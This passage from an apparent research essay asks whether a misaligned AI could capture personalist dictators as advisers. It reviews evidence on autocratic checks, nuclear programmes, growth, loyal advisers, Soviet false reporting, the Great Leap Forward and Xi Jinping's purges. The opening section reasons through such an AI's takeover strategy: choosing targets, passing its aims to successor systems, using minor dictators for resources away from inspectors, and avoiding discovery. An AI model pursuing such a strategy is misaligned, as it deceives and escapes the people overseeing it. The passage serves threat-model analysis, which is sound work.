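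One reason rulers may be the wrong targets is that so few AI companies matter. Forethought noted in April 2025 that only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever led the rankings on GPQA Diamond, a difficult science test. It estimated that by 2030 an AI company could afford to run millions or billions of copies of a system as efficient as the human brain. A misaligned system that helped design its successors might also pass its aims on to them, and through them reach every government and army that used the company's products, without persuading any ruler. Forethought also argues that a coup in the country that leads in AI, currently the United States and possibly China in future, could eventually give the plotters control over the rest of the world. Few other countries would offer an AI comparable power.

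In the earlier example, the single ruler was 25 times as exposed as the state that requires three independent consents. That state becomes the better target if it has more than 25 times as much of what the AI needs. The gap in computing power between the United States and most dictatorships is probably much larger than that.

However, an AI that ran as many copies could try several targets instead of choosing one, and a minor dictator might give it electricity, land and freedom from inspectors while it worked on the others. Harari thinks that if even a few dictators trusted AI, there could be far-reaching consequences for all of humanity. But every attempt risks discovery, and a failed attempt on a minor dictator could alert the governments and companies that matter most. The argument for better targets would be much weaker if one person took control of a leading AI state, since the easiest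 target would then be among the most valuable.

### The disputed questions

Several of these dangers could exist at once. How much weight each deserves depends on six questions:

- Does personal rule really remove the checks on a leader? Harari's argument requires that it does. If officers and officials can still refuse a dictator's orders in practice, an AI that won him over would gain less.
- Have advisers captured rulers before? Frequent cases among experienced autocrats would count against the idea that survivors are hard to fool.
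- Do a dictator's defences work on an AI? Purging or rotating advisers may be useless against software that returns with the next official's computer.
- Will autocrats rely on AI? Both Harari and Farrell's group need them to, whereas a ruler who put loyalty first might refuse.
- Can an AI steer the person it advises? Capture depends on this, whether the AI serves itself or a hidden master. The spiral of error does not, and neither does a coup by a ruler whose AI obeys him.
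- What would a captured state yield? If the answer is very little, dictators could be the easiest people in the world to manipulate and still not be worth an AI's trouble.

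## Do personalist rulers face fewer checks and decide more erratically?

A personalist dictator faces fewer checks by definition, but this may not change what the state does. Officials may stall, money may run out, and a leader nobody can overrule may still make much the same choices as a committee would. Researchers have therefore looked at wars, nuclear programmes and economic growth to see whether states under personal rule behave differently.

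Their findings bear on three claims that are easy to confuse: that personalist rulers make worse decisions on average, that their decisions vary more, and that what the state does depends more on who rules. In the invented example below, each country has two successive leaders, who each rule for four years.

| Country | Yearly growth under the first leader (%) | Yearly growth under the second leader (%) | Average (%) |
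|---|---|---|---|
| Stagnant | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
| Oil exporter | 7, −1, 6, 0 | −1, 7, 0, 6 | 3 |
| Leader-dependent | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 3 |

The stagnant country does worst, but it would do equally badly under any leader. The oil exporter's growth swings with the price of oil and averages 3 per cent under both leaders. In the leader-dependent country, growth is steady and on average no worse than the oil exporter's, but it falls by four percentage points a year when the leader changes. This is the only country where an adviser who captured the ruler would gain control of something that affects growth. An adviser's reach therefore depends directly on how much it matters who rules, and bad or erratic results are at most indirect evidence of that.

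### Starting wars

The political scientist Jessica Weeks (2012), in *Strongmen and Straw Men*, sorted dictatorships by whether insiders can punish the leader and whether the people who matter are civilians or officers. That gives four types:

| | Insiders can punish the leader | Nobody can |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian | Machine (Mexico under the Institutional Revolutionary Party) | Boss (Saddam Hussein's Iraq) |
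| Military | Junta (Argentina, 1976–1983) | Strongman (Idi Amin's Uganda) |

Weeks expected the civilian insiders of a machine to be sceptical about using force, and the officers of a junta to be readier to use it. Bosses and strongmen have no audience that can restrain or remove them, and she also expected them to be more warlike in character because of the kind of man who tends to reach that position. She tested this on militarised disputes, in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another. She found that juntas, bosses and strongmen were more belligerent than democracies, but machines were not.

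Juntas make it hard to infer weak checks from a record of aggression, because several people with a veto will not prevent a war they all favour. Argentina's officers removed Galtieri only after he had lost the Falklands War. Comparing bosses with machines is cleaner, since both are civilian and they differ in whether insiders can punish the leader.

Even that comparison does not separate the effect of the checks on a leader from the effect of his character. Suppose, with invented numbers, that reckless leaders start a dispute in 10 per cent of years and cautious ones in 2 per cent, regardless of the checks on them. If three-quarters of bosses are reckless but only a quarter of machine leaders are, bosses will start disputes in 8 per cent of years and machine leaders in 4 per cent, even though the checks made no difference.

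Wright used his yearly measure of personalism to study which dictatorships start conflicts and which collapse. Yearly scores allow a stricter test because a researcher can compare the same ruler before and after he broke his party's power, which holds his character roughly constant. This comparison could still mislead, since a leader who already plans a war has good reason to remove doubters first.

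### Seeking nuclear weapons

A nuclear weapons programme is better evidence of how much power a ruler has than a border clash, because it is expensive, lasts for years and may bring sanctions. To sustain one, a leader needs either steady support from the people around him or steady control over them.

Most earlier studies had found that democracies and autocracies were about equally likely to seek nuclear weapons. Way and Weeks (2014), in *Making It Personal*, blamed this on the habit of putting all dictators in one group. It is easy to see how that could hide a difference. Suppose that in some period 2 per cent of democracies start a programme, along with 1 per cent of party-based and military regimes and 5 per cent of personalist ones. If a quarter of autocracies are personalist, the rate for autocracies as a whole is

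0.75 × 1% + 0.25 × 5% = 2%

which is the same as for democracies. When Way and Weeks separated the types in the real data, they found that personalist regimes were substantially more likely than the others to pursue nuclear weapons. The result held when they changed the dates assigned to nuclear programmes and the other factors they controlled for.

In a 2012 draft, Way and Weeks gave two reasons to expect personalist rulers to be more likely than others to seek nuclear weapons. The first is that they have a stronger motive, because a bomb can protect a regime as well as a country. An unpopular dictator may fear that a foreign power will topple him even if it does not want his territory. North Korea, for example, sped up its nuclear programme after the United States overthrew Saddam Hussein. The second reason is that personalist rulers face fewer people at home who can object to the cost.

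Only the second reason concerns a ruler's freedom to act. If personalist dictators start more nuclear programmes because they have more to fear, the higher rate shows that they want the bomb more, not that they are freer to pursue it. Both reasons probably contribute, but it's hard to say how much each does. Few states have tried to build nuclear weapons, so a handful of cases such as Libya, Iraq and North Korea strongly affect any estimate.

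Ellen Park studied 1,400 leaders who held office between 1945 and 2000 and found that personal attributes such as college major, social background and military experience help predict whether a leader will pursue nuclear weapons. This suggests that such decisions depend on the individual leader in many countries. Evidence about personalism in particular would require comparing how well the same attributes predict the decision when a leader can act alone and when a party or cabinet can stop him.

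Deciding to build a bomb also doesn't guarantee getting one. Braut-Hegghammer, in *Why some dictators get nuclear weapons*, points out that some dictators who sought nuclear weapons succeeded, some came close and others failed spectacularly. She studied Iraq and Libya, both under personalist rule. Although nobody in Libya had the authority to stop him, Qaddafi pursued nuclear weapons until 2003 and never got them.

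A ruler's reach therefore depends on whether other people can refuse him and whether the state can do what he orders. The earlier calculations used a 0.9 chance that officials would carry out a captured ruler's orders. That may be fair for a decree or an arrest, but it is too high for a complicated project. If a weapons programme has 20 stages and each has a 95 per cent chance of success, the whole programme has only a 36 per cent chance. A dictator captured by an AI might be able to have anyone jailed the same day but be unable to get a working reactor in ten years, unless the AI could supply the missing expertise.

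### Growth under personal rule

Researchers can compare economic growth across all countries, which gives them thousands of observations. Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu (2025), in *The Personalist Penalty*, compared growth in 176 countries from 1961 to 2010. Growth averaged 2.4 per cent a year in democracies, 2.31 per cent in autocracies with working institutions and 1.37 per cent in personalist autocracies. Over fifty years, a gap of one percentage point compounds to a 64 per cent difference in income.

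Raw averages may only show that personalist dictators tend to rule countries that were already in trouble. The authors therefore estimated an equation of roughly this form:

y = aA + pP + past income + country effect + year effect + error

Here y is the logarithm of income per person in a given country and year. A is 1 in any autocracy and 0 in a democracy, while P is 1 only in a personalist autocracy. The country effect accounts for a country's permanent features, such as geography, and the year effect accounts for worldwide shocks. The equation includes income from the previous four years because governments often fall during slumps, and a decline that began before a new regime would otherwise be counted as its effect. The gap between personalist and other autocracies is p, and the gap between personalist autocracies and democracies is a + p.

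The paper identifies personalist autocracies in six different ways. One is an index of power consolidation by Jennifer Gandhi and Jane Lawrence Sumner, which draws on facts such as how many posts the ruler holds and whether his relatives are in office. Two others are Geddes and colleagues' regime labels and their later score based on eight indicators. The rest are Polity's rating of executive constraints, an index of presidentialism from V-Dem (a research project that surveys experts on each country), and a count of the branches of government that can veto a change of policy.

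| Measure of personalism | Estimated gap in income between personalist and other autocracies, first year (%) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Power consolidation | −0.99 | 0.34 |
| Regime labels | −0.64 | 0.44 |
| Eight-indicator score | 0.12 | 0.34 |
| Executive constraints | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| Presidentialism | 0.23 | 0.39 |
| Veto players | −0.86 | 0.31 |

As a rule of thumb, an estimate must be about twice its standard error to be distinguishable from zero, and two of the six are. With the power consolidation index, a country that moves from democracy to personalist autocracy has an income about 1 per cent lower in the first year, while autocracies with working institutions do no worse than democracies. With the eight-indicator score, which is the closest of the six to personalism as political scientists usually define it, the estimate shows no penalty. Its range of compatible values,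 roughly −0.5 to 0.8, excludes a loss as large as 1 per cent.

The results differ because the measures pick out different regimes, not because the datasets cover different countries. Each measure's results changed little when it was run on the countries and years that the others cover. Among autocracies, the power consolidation index and the eight-indicator score have a correlation of only 0.125. If two yes-or-no measures each called half of all cases personalist and had that correlation, they would agree about 56 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The eight indicators put more weight on the secret police and the army, and the index puts more on political office. Relatives in the ministries may hurt an economy more than a loyal presidential guard does, though nobody has shown this.

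The result for veto players is less relevant than it looks. Blattman and colleagues define personalism broadly, as rule by one person or a small elite. The veto-player measure puts three-quarters of all observations of autocracies on the personalist side, which must include many regimes run by parties. An economist may see little difference between one ruler and a small elite, but the number of people who can refuse matters a great deal to an adviser who wants to capture a state.

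Using the power consolidation index, the study found that private investment fell by about 4 per cent in personalist autocracies compared with other autocracies, while public investment hardly changed. One explanation it discusses is that owners invest less when no legislature or party can stop the ruler from seizing what they build. If that is right, investors believe that personalist rulers are unchecked. They could be wrong about a particular ruler, but they have more reason than most people to judge correctly because their money is at risk.

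These estimates compare averages, so they don't measure how erratic decisions are. The raw growth figures vary much more in autocracies than in democracies, but that is true of both kinds of autocracy. Knutsen (2018), in *Autocracy and Variation in Economic Development Outcomes*, found the same contrast both across countries and within countries over time, using data from more than 180 states and territories that go back to 1789. He also found that single-party autocracies grew faster than personalist regimes and monarchies, which supports the claim about averages but doesn't show that personalist regimes vary more than other autocracies. An economy can also swing because of droughts, wars or the price of copper, even if its ruler decides consistently.

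### Does it matter who the dictator is?

Dictators often get credit for high growth that could be due to chance. Easterly and Pennings give Deng Xiaoping, Lee Kuan Yew and Paul Kagame as the usual examples of "benevolent autocrats", whom journalists and scholars praise for the high growth during their rule. Suppose that a hundred dictators rule for ten years each and have no effect on growth, which varies at random from year to year with a standard deviation of five percentage points. About three of them would still have a decade in which growth averaged at least three points above normal.

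*Do Leaders Matter?* (2005), by the economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken, avoids this problem by studying leaders who died in office from illness or accident. The timing of such deaths usually has nothing to do with where the economy is heading, so if growth shifts unusually sharply after them, the change of leader is a likely cause. The test counts shifts in either direction. If growth changed by +3, −3, +2 and −2 points after four deaths, the average change would be zero because good leaders had given way to bad ones about as often as the reverse, but leaders would clearly have mattered.

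Jones and Olken found that growth shifted after these deaths. The effect was strongest in autocracies, especially those where parties and legislatures placed few limits on the ruler, and they found no clear effect in democracies. This is the most direct growth evidence on reach, because the ruler changes while the rest of the country stays roughly the same.

Jones and Olken's finding has two weaknesses as evidence about capture. When a dictator dies, his successor may spend years fighting rivals for control, and that struggle could hurt growth even if the dictator's own decisions had mattered little. Jones and Olken also compared countries by their institutions rather than by yearly personalism scores, which came later. Their result makes it likely that a personalist ruler's decisions matter more than those of a leader with a strong party, but they did not measure that difference directly.

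### From weak checks to capture

This evidence gives decent support to the idea that an unchecked ruler has more influence over what his country does. Personalist regimes seek nuclear weapons more often, civilian dictatorships with strong insiders are no more warlike than democracies, and the death of an autocrat tends to change his country's growth. The evidence that personalist rulers make worse decisions is weaker, since the result for growth depends on the choice of measure. There is very little evidence that they are more erratic than other dictators.

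Hindsight in the coding could account for some of these links, since historians are more likely to describe a ruler as a tyrant who ignored advice if he started a ruinous war. The growth results give some reassurance, because the two clear penalties come from measures based largely on things outsiders can observe, such as the ruler's posts and the branches of government, while hindsight should produce the largest penalties for measures that rely on experts' judgement. The worry is harder to dismiss for wars and nuclear programmes, because a war or a secret reactor would probably influence a historian's view of who was in charge.

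The larger gap in the argument is that a ruler can be free of checks without being open to advice. A dictator who invades a neighbouring country against the wishes of every general is unchecked, but he has also ignored their advice. Blattman and colleagues mention a theory that rulers who decide alone are more susceptible to special interests, but their estimates don't test it.

An adviser can have more influence through a weaker ruler if that ruler follows advice more often. In a hypothetical example, one ruler's officials carry out all of his orders, but he follows only one in twenty of his adviser's suggestions. A second ruler follows half of his adviser's suggestions, and his officials carry out half of his orders. A suggestion is carried out with probability 1/20 × 1 = 0.05 under the first ruler and 1/2 × 1/2 = 0.25 under the second. The adviser is five times as likely to succeed with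 the weaker ruler, which makes him the better target. Research on war and growth might show which ruler has more power over his state, but not which is more likely to follow advice.

The simplest way to learn more would be to repeat the study of leaders' deaths using each dictator's personalism score from the year before he died. If rulers with more personal power have more effect on their countries, economic growth should change more after the deaths of high-scoring rulers. But only a few dozen leaders since 1945 have died in the way the study requires, so a few unusual cases could decide the result once the leaders were divided by score. Following individual rulers as their scores rose would help to separate the effect of a ruler's character from that of his freedom to act. This would be particularly useful for decisions he made soon after he gained or lost a check for reasons outside his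 control, such as the sudden death of a powerful rival.

The most useful evidence would come from the files of fallen regimes. Minutes and memoranda can show what the ruler initially wanted, what each adviser proposed, what the ruler then ordered and what his officials did. With enough of these records, researchers could count how often a ruler changed his mind on advice and how often officials carried out his orders. These counts would give separate estimates of his susceptibility to advice and his reach.

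## Loyal circles and false reports, from Soviet planning to the Great Leap Forward

How often a ruler follows advice depends partly on whom he chooses as advisers. A dictator can usually appoint the best economists and generals in the country, yet many prefer old friends, relatives and former bodyguards. The economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin explained this preference in "Dictators and Their Viziers" (2011), which the political scientist Scott Gehlbach calls the first model of the trade-off between loyalty and competence in autocracies. In their account, an able adviser is also dangerous, because he can tell when he would gain by betraying the ruler.

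### The price of ability

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an able adviser allows a policy disaster in 5 per cent of years and betrays the ruler in 10 per cent. A loyal but mediocre adviser allows a disaster in 20 per cent of years and betrays the ruler in only 1 per cent. A disaster costs the ruler 1, and losing office costs him L. His expected loss each year is then

0.05 + 0.10 × L with the able adviser

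0.20 + 0.01 × L with the loyal one

The two expected losses are equal when 0.09 × L = 0.15, so the ruler prefers the loyal adviser once L exceeds about 1.67. If losing office is as bad for him as one disaster, he expects to lose 0.15 with the able adviser and 0.21 with the loyal one, so he hires the able one. If losing office is five times as bad, he expects to lose 0.55 with the able adviser and 0.25 with the loyal one. He then hires the loyal one and accepts an 89 per cent chance of at least one disaster in ten years, instead of 40 per cent. This choice is sensible for him because he counts only his own losses, but it may be terrible for the country.

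L is probably higher for personalist dictators than for most other autocrats, because they more often end up in exile, in prison or dead. Geddes and colleagues found that this happened to 69 per cent of personalists and 37 per cent of dominant-party leaders. If such an end counts as a loss of 3 and a quiet retirement as a loss of 0, the average L is 2.07 for personalists and 1.11 for dominant-party leaders. With these values, the personalist would hire the loyal man and the party leader would hire the able one.

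The example simply assumes that ability and betrayal go together. In their later paper, *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, Egorov and Sonin derive the link. An adviser there has one task, which is to find out whether the ruler is in danger, and his ability is the accuracy with which he can tell. If he reports danger, the ruler takes costly precautions and survives. If he sees danger and hides it, the ruler may fall, and the opposition will reward the adviser. But if the adviser has misread the signs and the ruler was safe all along, the ruler punishes him for lying. He therefore betrays the ruler only if

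R > w + (w + π) × (1 − p) / p

where R is the opposition's reward, w is his pay for an honest report, π is the punishment and p is how sure he is that the danger is real.

Suppose the ruler is in danger in 20 per cent of years, w is 1 and π is 9. Suppose also that the opposition's offer is above 3.1 in half of cases and above 11 in a tenth of them.

| | Able adviser (right 95% of the time) | Mediocre adviser (right 80% of the time) |
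|---|---|---|
| How sure he is when he sees signs of danger | 83% | 50% |
| Smallest reward that would tempt him | 3.1 | 11 |
| Yearly chance that the ruler falls | 10.5% | 5.6% |
| Yearly chance of precautions the ruler did not need | 2% | 14% |

The mediocre adviser stays loyal because he doesn't trust his own judgement enough to gamble on it, not because he is fonder of the ruler than the able adviser is. The mediocre adviser makes mistakes, but the ruler is safer with him.

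All of this is highly simplified. In *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (The Moscow Times, 2013), one of the two economists called the 2011 version a "toy model", useful for a rough idea of how things work but often impractical for precise estimates and forecasts. The later paper cites five empirical studies as confirming the trade-off in practice.

### How repression raises the stakes

The 2011 model was static, while the later one follows a series of power struggles in which each winner decides whether to execute or spare the loser. A ruler who has already executed rivals has no reputation for mercy left to protect, and killing the next one may buy him a period without challengers, so he always does it. His rivals know this, so if they overthrow him, they will normally kill him too, because he would be too dangerous if he came back.

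In Egorov and Sonin's model, two rivals who have never killed anyone may spare each other, which makes losing office bearable. They point out that 17 of Mexico's 54 nineteenth-century leaders held the post more than once, and that General Santa Anna returned at least five times. But if everyone in the model expects the winner to execute the loser whatever the loser did in the past, nobody gains by being merciful, and the killing continues.

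Repression therefore raises L. In the first example, a ruler who has killed nobody might have an L of 1 and hire the able adviser. If executing a rival raises his L to 5, he will replace the able adviser with the loyal one, and the chance of a disaster will rise from 5 to 20 per cent a year. Egorov and Sonin call a regime that becomes repressive and incompetent in this way a "degenerate autocracy". They also find that more effective repression leads to less able advisers, presumably because a ruler with fewer challengers has more to lose.

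The theory predicts that a dictator may start with brilliant people and end up with mediocre ones. Francisco Franco seems to be an exception, because he brought in capable economic reformers in the late 1950s, about twenty years into his rule. But Egorov and Sonin note that repression had fallen drastically by then. Long-serving dictators may also seem to get worse because rulers who make serious mistakes early on often fall, so those who last tend to be the ones whose first years went well. Their later years would look worse on average even if they never replaced an adviser.

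Repression can also deprive a ruler of information even if his circle doesn't change, because frightened citizens hide their discontent. In 1998 the economist Ronald Wintrobe called this the "dictator's dilemma", because repression could therefore leave the ruler less secure. Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues re-examine his claim in *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?* (2024).

### What Putin heard before the invasion

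Egorov and Sonin's main application is Vladimir Putin's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. In an interview for Kellogg Insight's *How Autocracies Unravel* (2023), Egorov said Putin's economic policies in his first term were relatively sound and he resisted calls to squander oil money. Later, according to *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, he relied more and more on old personal connections and gave high government posts to as many as seven former bodyguards. By the time of the invasion, Egorov told Kellogg Insight, only a few people close to Putin took part in such decisions, and they "acted like yes-men".

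This fits the theory's account of whom a threatened ruler appoints, but it fits less well with the model's ruler, who always acts on his adviser's report and goes wrong because the adviser is mistaken or lying. Egorov says that people spoke up about the dangers of an invasion, and the paper states that Putin ignored the public and private advice of military and foreign affairs experts unless it fully supported the war. Better advisers might not have helped Putin, since he received good advice and rejected it.

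A televised meeting on 21 February 2022 illustrates how hard it was to object to Putin. He called on members of his security council, one after another, to say whether Russia should recognise two separatist regions of Ukraine. When Sergei Naryshkin, the head of foreign intelligence, answered hesitantly, Putin told him to speak plainly, and Naryshkin then backed recognition. The scene makes it plausible that officials softened bad news, but it was a public performance, and Naryshkin may have been franker in private. Putin's briefing papers remain secret, so outsiders cannot check what officials told him, and the paper describes the evidence on his decision-making as anecdotal.

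Another difficulty is that the equations imply the opposite mistake from the one Egorov and Sonin blame for the invasion. As L rises, the ruler chooses advisers who make him less likely to fall, and the extra mistakes are false alarms that lead him to take unnecessary precautions (the last row of the table). Yet Egorov and Sonin attribute the invasion to an inner circle that failed to warn Putin of the likely consequences. They add that incompetent advisers may give bad advice on matters where the ruler's survival is not directly at stake, which is plausible but extends the model rather than following from it. The invasion could also count as an unnecessary precaution if Putin wrongly believed that an independent-minded Ukraine threatened his rule.

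Hindsight affects this case, as it does the coding of regimes. Egorov and Sonin chose their examples, from Nicholas II's entry into the First World War to Saddam Hussein's invasion of Kuwait, because they ended badly, and they concede that people could give reasons for each decision beforehand. In the April 2023 version of *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, they expected the war to bring down the regime "with a high probability". The March 2026 version mentions a lot of damage to the regime but omits the prediction. In *Modern Imperialism and the Origins of the Russia-Ukraine War*, Sonin (2024) accepts that a single model can hardly explain how the war began and looks to imperialism for an explanation.

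### Soviet managers and their figures

Advisers near the top can only pass on what they receive from below, and in a planned economy almost everyone below had a reason to exaggerate. In the Soviet Union, planners gave each factory and farm an output target that had the force of law. A director whose monthly output fell one percentage point short lost a bonus usually worth 20 to 50 per cent of his basic salary, and repeated failure could damage his career. He might miss the target because supplies failed to arrive or Moscow suddenly raised it. He could then report output that did not exist, a practice Soviet officials called *pripiski*, or "add-ons".

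Harrison (2010), in *Forging Success*, studied this kind of fraud using records from Soviet courts and Communist Party investigators. In cases where the records allow a comparison, false output averaged 25 per cent of the plan in the trials and 22 per cent in the party investigations. These averages exaggerate the size of the typical fraud, since investigators were more likely to notice a big one. Harrison found only 88 proven cases in party files covering two decades, in a country with tens of thousands of enterprises, and he infers that far more petty frauds went unreported.

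A lie about goods is hard to keep up if a buyer is waiting for them, so managers often brought the buyer into the scheme. In November 1960, for example, officials in the Ovruch district of Ukraine needed to deliver potatoes they did not have. The state procurement office gave local farms receipts for 2,000 tons, supposedly in storage until spring, and paid them 340 roubles a ton, or 680,000 roubles. The farms agreed to pay 700 roubles for every ton they failed to deliver. In spring there were no potatoes, so the farms paid 1.4 million roubles. The records showed that the farms had met the plan and that the procurement office had bought and resold 2,000 tons at the proper margin, but the farms had lost 720,000 roubles and the industrial towns of eastern Ukraine had gone without the potatoes.

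The officials who should have exposed such schemes often took part. When a tank factory in Chelyabinsk fell behind in September 1943, the provincial party secretary told the director to produce the missing 44 per cent of the month's output by 5 October. On 2 October the factory reported to Moscow that it had exceeded the plan, but it didn't complete the plan until 15 October. The minister then congratulated the director on winning third prize in a national competition. The scheme was probably exposed because the workers knew they hadn't earned the prize.

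Soviet leaders sometimes punished plan fraud harshly and sometimes overlooked it. After a secret decree in July 1946, courts held 160 trials for plan fraud by the following June, usually sent the offenders to prison, and passed four death sentences. By comparison, in 1948 alone Soviet courts jailed more than 300,000 people for at least six years under a new law on theft of state property. Party leaders often could not tell whether a manager had broken the rules for himself or for the good of the plan, and they were reluctant to lose a useful manager. Bosses commonly retaliated against subordinates who reported fraud.

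Terror alone therefore does not explain the false figures. Managers were encouraged to lie by their fear of missing the plan, but the threat of prison discouraged them. The large schemes between buyers and sellers were absent from the wartime cases. They first appeared in Stalin's last years and spread under his milder successor, Nikita Khrushchev. False reporting did not require personal rule either. Khrushchev's colleagues in the party leadership were able to remove him in 1964, whereas no one could have removed Stalin.

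### The Ryazan affair

The worst year in Harrison's party files is 1960, during Khrushchev's campaign to match American meat consumption per head by 1965. Annual meat deliveries would have to rise from 8 million tons to more than 20 million, or about 14 per cent a year for seven years. Aleksei Larionov, the party chief of Ryazan province, south-east of Moscow, made ambitious promises to lead the way. Khrushchev accepted the promises without question and endorsed them publicly, and other provinces then made similar ones.

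Reported deliveries rose sharply at first. Farms slaughtered their herds, including horses, which produced real meat that year but left fewer animals for later. Provinces also bought meat from one another and delivered it to the state again, so the same meat was counted more than once. One province could do this for a while, but not once its neighbours all needed meat for the same purpose.

By October 1960 the apparent success had left Ryazan's collective farms with 2.6 million roubles in the bank and debts of 350.2 million. Many could no longer pay their workers, who stopped coming to work. The scandal became public in January 1961. Larionov shot himself, other regional leaders lost their positions, and in May the government introduced prison sentences of up to three years for false accounting. Leonid Brezhnev called the affair "a shameful business" in his notes for the speech that led to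 Khrushchev's removal.

A ruler who knew that officials lied might have hoped to correct for it. In 1956 the economist Alec Nove suggested that Soviet managers probably cheated about as much in one year as in another, so growth figures would be roughly right. Suppose true output rises from 100 to 103. If everyone overstates by 10 per cent in both years, reported output rises from 110 to 113.3, which is still 3 per cent growth. But if overstatement rises from 10 to 20 per cent, reported output rises from 110 to 123.6, which is more than 12 per cent growth. Harrison's cases cluster in waves, which counts against Nove's assumption. The wave of 1960 also suggests that a leader's figures may become least reliable when he is pushing hardest for results.

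### From a village harvest to a famine

In the Ryazan affair, people went without meat that had been reported but never existed. False figures can do far more harm when the state uses them to decide how much food to take. China's Great Leap Forward (1958 to 1962) is the worst example. Mao Zedong combined economic reforms with a political campaign to rapidly industrialise a mainly agricultural country. Local officials competed to announce record harvests, and those who expressed doubts risked being treated as political enemies. The famine that followed killed tens of millions of people. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* says that Mao nearly lost his dominance of the party because of the campaign.

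An invented village shows how exaggeration could turn into hunger. It has 300 people and harvests 100 tonnes of grain. The village leader reports 20 per cent more than that. Officials in the commune, the county and the province each add another 20 per cent to the figure they receive, so the harvest grows on its way to Beijing:

100 × 1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 ≈ 207 tonnes

The government takes 30 per cent of the harvest for the cities, export and its reserves. On an honest count it would take 30 tonnes and leave 70, or 233 kilograms for each villager. On the reported figure it takes 62 tonnes and leaves 38, or about 126 kilograms each. If a person needs 200 kilograms a year, the village has gone from a modest surplus to starvation, though the harvest and the procurement rate are the same.

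Even small exaggerations can cause a shortage. If each level added only 10 per cent, Beijing would see 146 tonnes and take 44, leaving about 187 kilograms per person, which is already too little. The danger also grows from year to year. An apparent surplus makes it seem safe to send farm workers to build dams and make steel, as China did in 1958. If the village's next harvest falls to 80 tonnes and nobody dares to report less than the year before, procurement of 62 tonnes leaves only 18.

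Mao received warnings, including a private letter in the summer of 1959 in which the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the Great Leap's exaggerations. Mao circulated the letter among the party's leaders, denounced Peng and dismissed him. That August the government sharply cut its claim for the 1958 harvest, but it also began a campaign against people who shared Peng's doubts. Admitting that there was no hidden grain had become more dangerous for a county official than continuing to collect grain.

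### Misinformed or captured?

Khrushchev and Mao both made ruinous decisions based on other people's lies, but neither case meets the definition of capture. The Ovruch officials wanted to meet their target, and Larionov wanted to rise in the party. Thousands of others had similar aims, and together they gave each ruler a false picture that none of them had designed. Nobody pursued a goal of their own over many years by using the false figures to steer either ruler.

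Such a picture might still help someone who did have such a goal. Suppose an adviser lies to a ruler who has five other sources, each with a 50 per cent chance of contradicting the lie. The lie goes unchallenged only about 3 per cent of the time. If four of the five are yes-men who never contradict anything the ruler wants to hear, a welcome lie goes unchallenged half the time. The yes-men help only with welcome lies, and an adviser who wanted Mao to slow the campaign down would have had all of them against him. A circle of flatterers probably makes it easier to push a ruler further in the direction he already favours, and harder to make him change direction.

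Egorov and Sonin come closer to describing capture in *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, where they observe that a dictator who depends on subordinates for information is in effect sharing power with them. Using a distinction from the economics of organisations, they write that the subordinates have the "real authority" even if the dictator has the formal authority. But the ruler in their model chooses mediocre advisers partly to limit this danger, since an adviser who cannot judge when to betray him is less likely to try. Such an adviser would presumably also find it hard to manipulate the ruler for years. The preference for loyalty may therefore leave a ruler worse informed but harder for any one person to capture. An able adviser whom no opposition could reward would remove this trade-off, which might be part of an AI's appeal to a dictator.

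False reports about things people can see are also a poor basis for lasting control. Larionov kept up his story for about two years, until the missing meat became too obvious to hide. An adviser who lied about a plot, a foreign government's intentions or a minister's loyalty could go undetected for much longer, because the ruler would have no visible evidence, such as empty shop shelves, to check the report against. If the ruler arrested the supposed plotters and no coup followed, he might take that as proof that the warning had been right.

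## Personal rule and upward reporting in China under Xi Jinping

After Mao's death in 1976, the leaders of the Chinese Communist Party tried to keep any one man from gaining such power again. They limited the state presidency to two terms, developed informal retirement ages, and divided the main areas of policy among the members of the Politburo Standing Committee, the small group at the top of the party. Xi Jinping, party leader since November 2012, has undone much of this. If personal power cuts a ruler off from the truth, official reports in China should have become less reliable under him.

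### How Xi gained control of the party

Xi gained much of his power through newly created posts. *Dictator's Shadow* (Gueorguiev 2018) lists twelve leading posts that he held by 2018. His predecessors had held seven of them, and the other five were new and covered matters such as national security, economic reform and the internet. Many of the twelve were in "leading groups", informal committees that often have more influence than the ministries they coordinate. The group on reform, for example, could take up anything from financial markets to environmental regulation, including matters that other leaders had previously handled.

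In March 2018 the national legislature abolished the term limit on the presidency. The presidency is the weaker of Xi's main offices, and the party leadership never had a term limit, as Esarey and Han point out in *The Xi Jinping Effect*. The change mattered mostly as a signal that Xi, unlike Hu Jintao, might not step down after ten years.

Under the informal retirement rule, leaders who were 67 at a party congress could serve another term, but those who were 68 or older had to retire. In 2017 Xi followed the rule and used the vacancies to promote his allies, although the new Standing Committee still included men linked to both earlier leaders. At the 2022 congress he disregarded it, staying on at 69 and keeping General Zhang Youxia in the Politburo at 72. Premier Li Keqiang and Wang Yang left the Standing Committee at 67, although the rule allowed them another term. Hu Chunhua, once seen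 as a possible successor, lost his Politburo seat at 59, and Xi's allies filled the new Standing Committee.

Xi then turned on the men he had chosen to run the armed forces. The Central Military Commission, the party body that commands them, had seven members after the 2022 congress.

| Member in 2022 | What happened by November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Xi Jinping | Still chairs the commission |
| Li Shangfu | The party expelled him in June 2024 |
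| He Weidong | The party expelled him in October 2025 |
| Miao Hua | The party expelled him in October 2025 |
| Zhang Youxia | Came under investigation in January 2026; the party expelled him in the autumn |
| Liu Zhenli | Came under investigation in January 2026; the party expelled him in the autumn |
| Zhang Shengmin | Became vice-chairman in October 2025 and joined the Politburo a year later |

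Zhang Youxia had been one of Xi's close allies. The Rio Times' *China's Military Purge Explained for US Readers* (2026) reported that the army's newspaper accused him and Liu of damaging Xi's authority and hurting combat effectiveness. By February 2026, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, had counted more than 100 senior officers removed since 2022. As the purge continued, Okezone's *China Luncurkan Fase Baru Kampanye Antikorupsi* (2026) reported in November that four more major generals had left the legislature.

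The only officer still on the commission with Xi made his career investigating other officers. If a false report about the army's readiness reached the commission, only one officer, rather than six, could now contradict it. Xi has other sources of information, though, and the six may never have been outspoken.

### Is China still a party regime?

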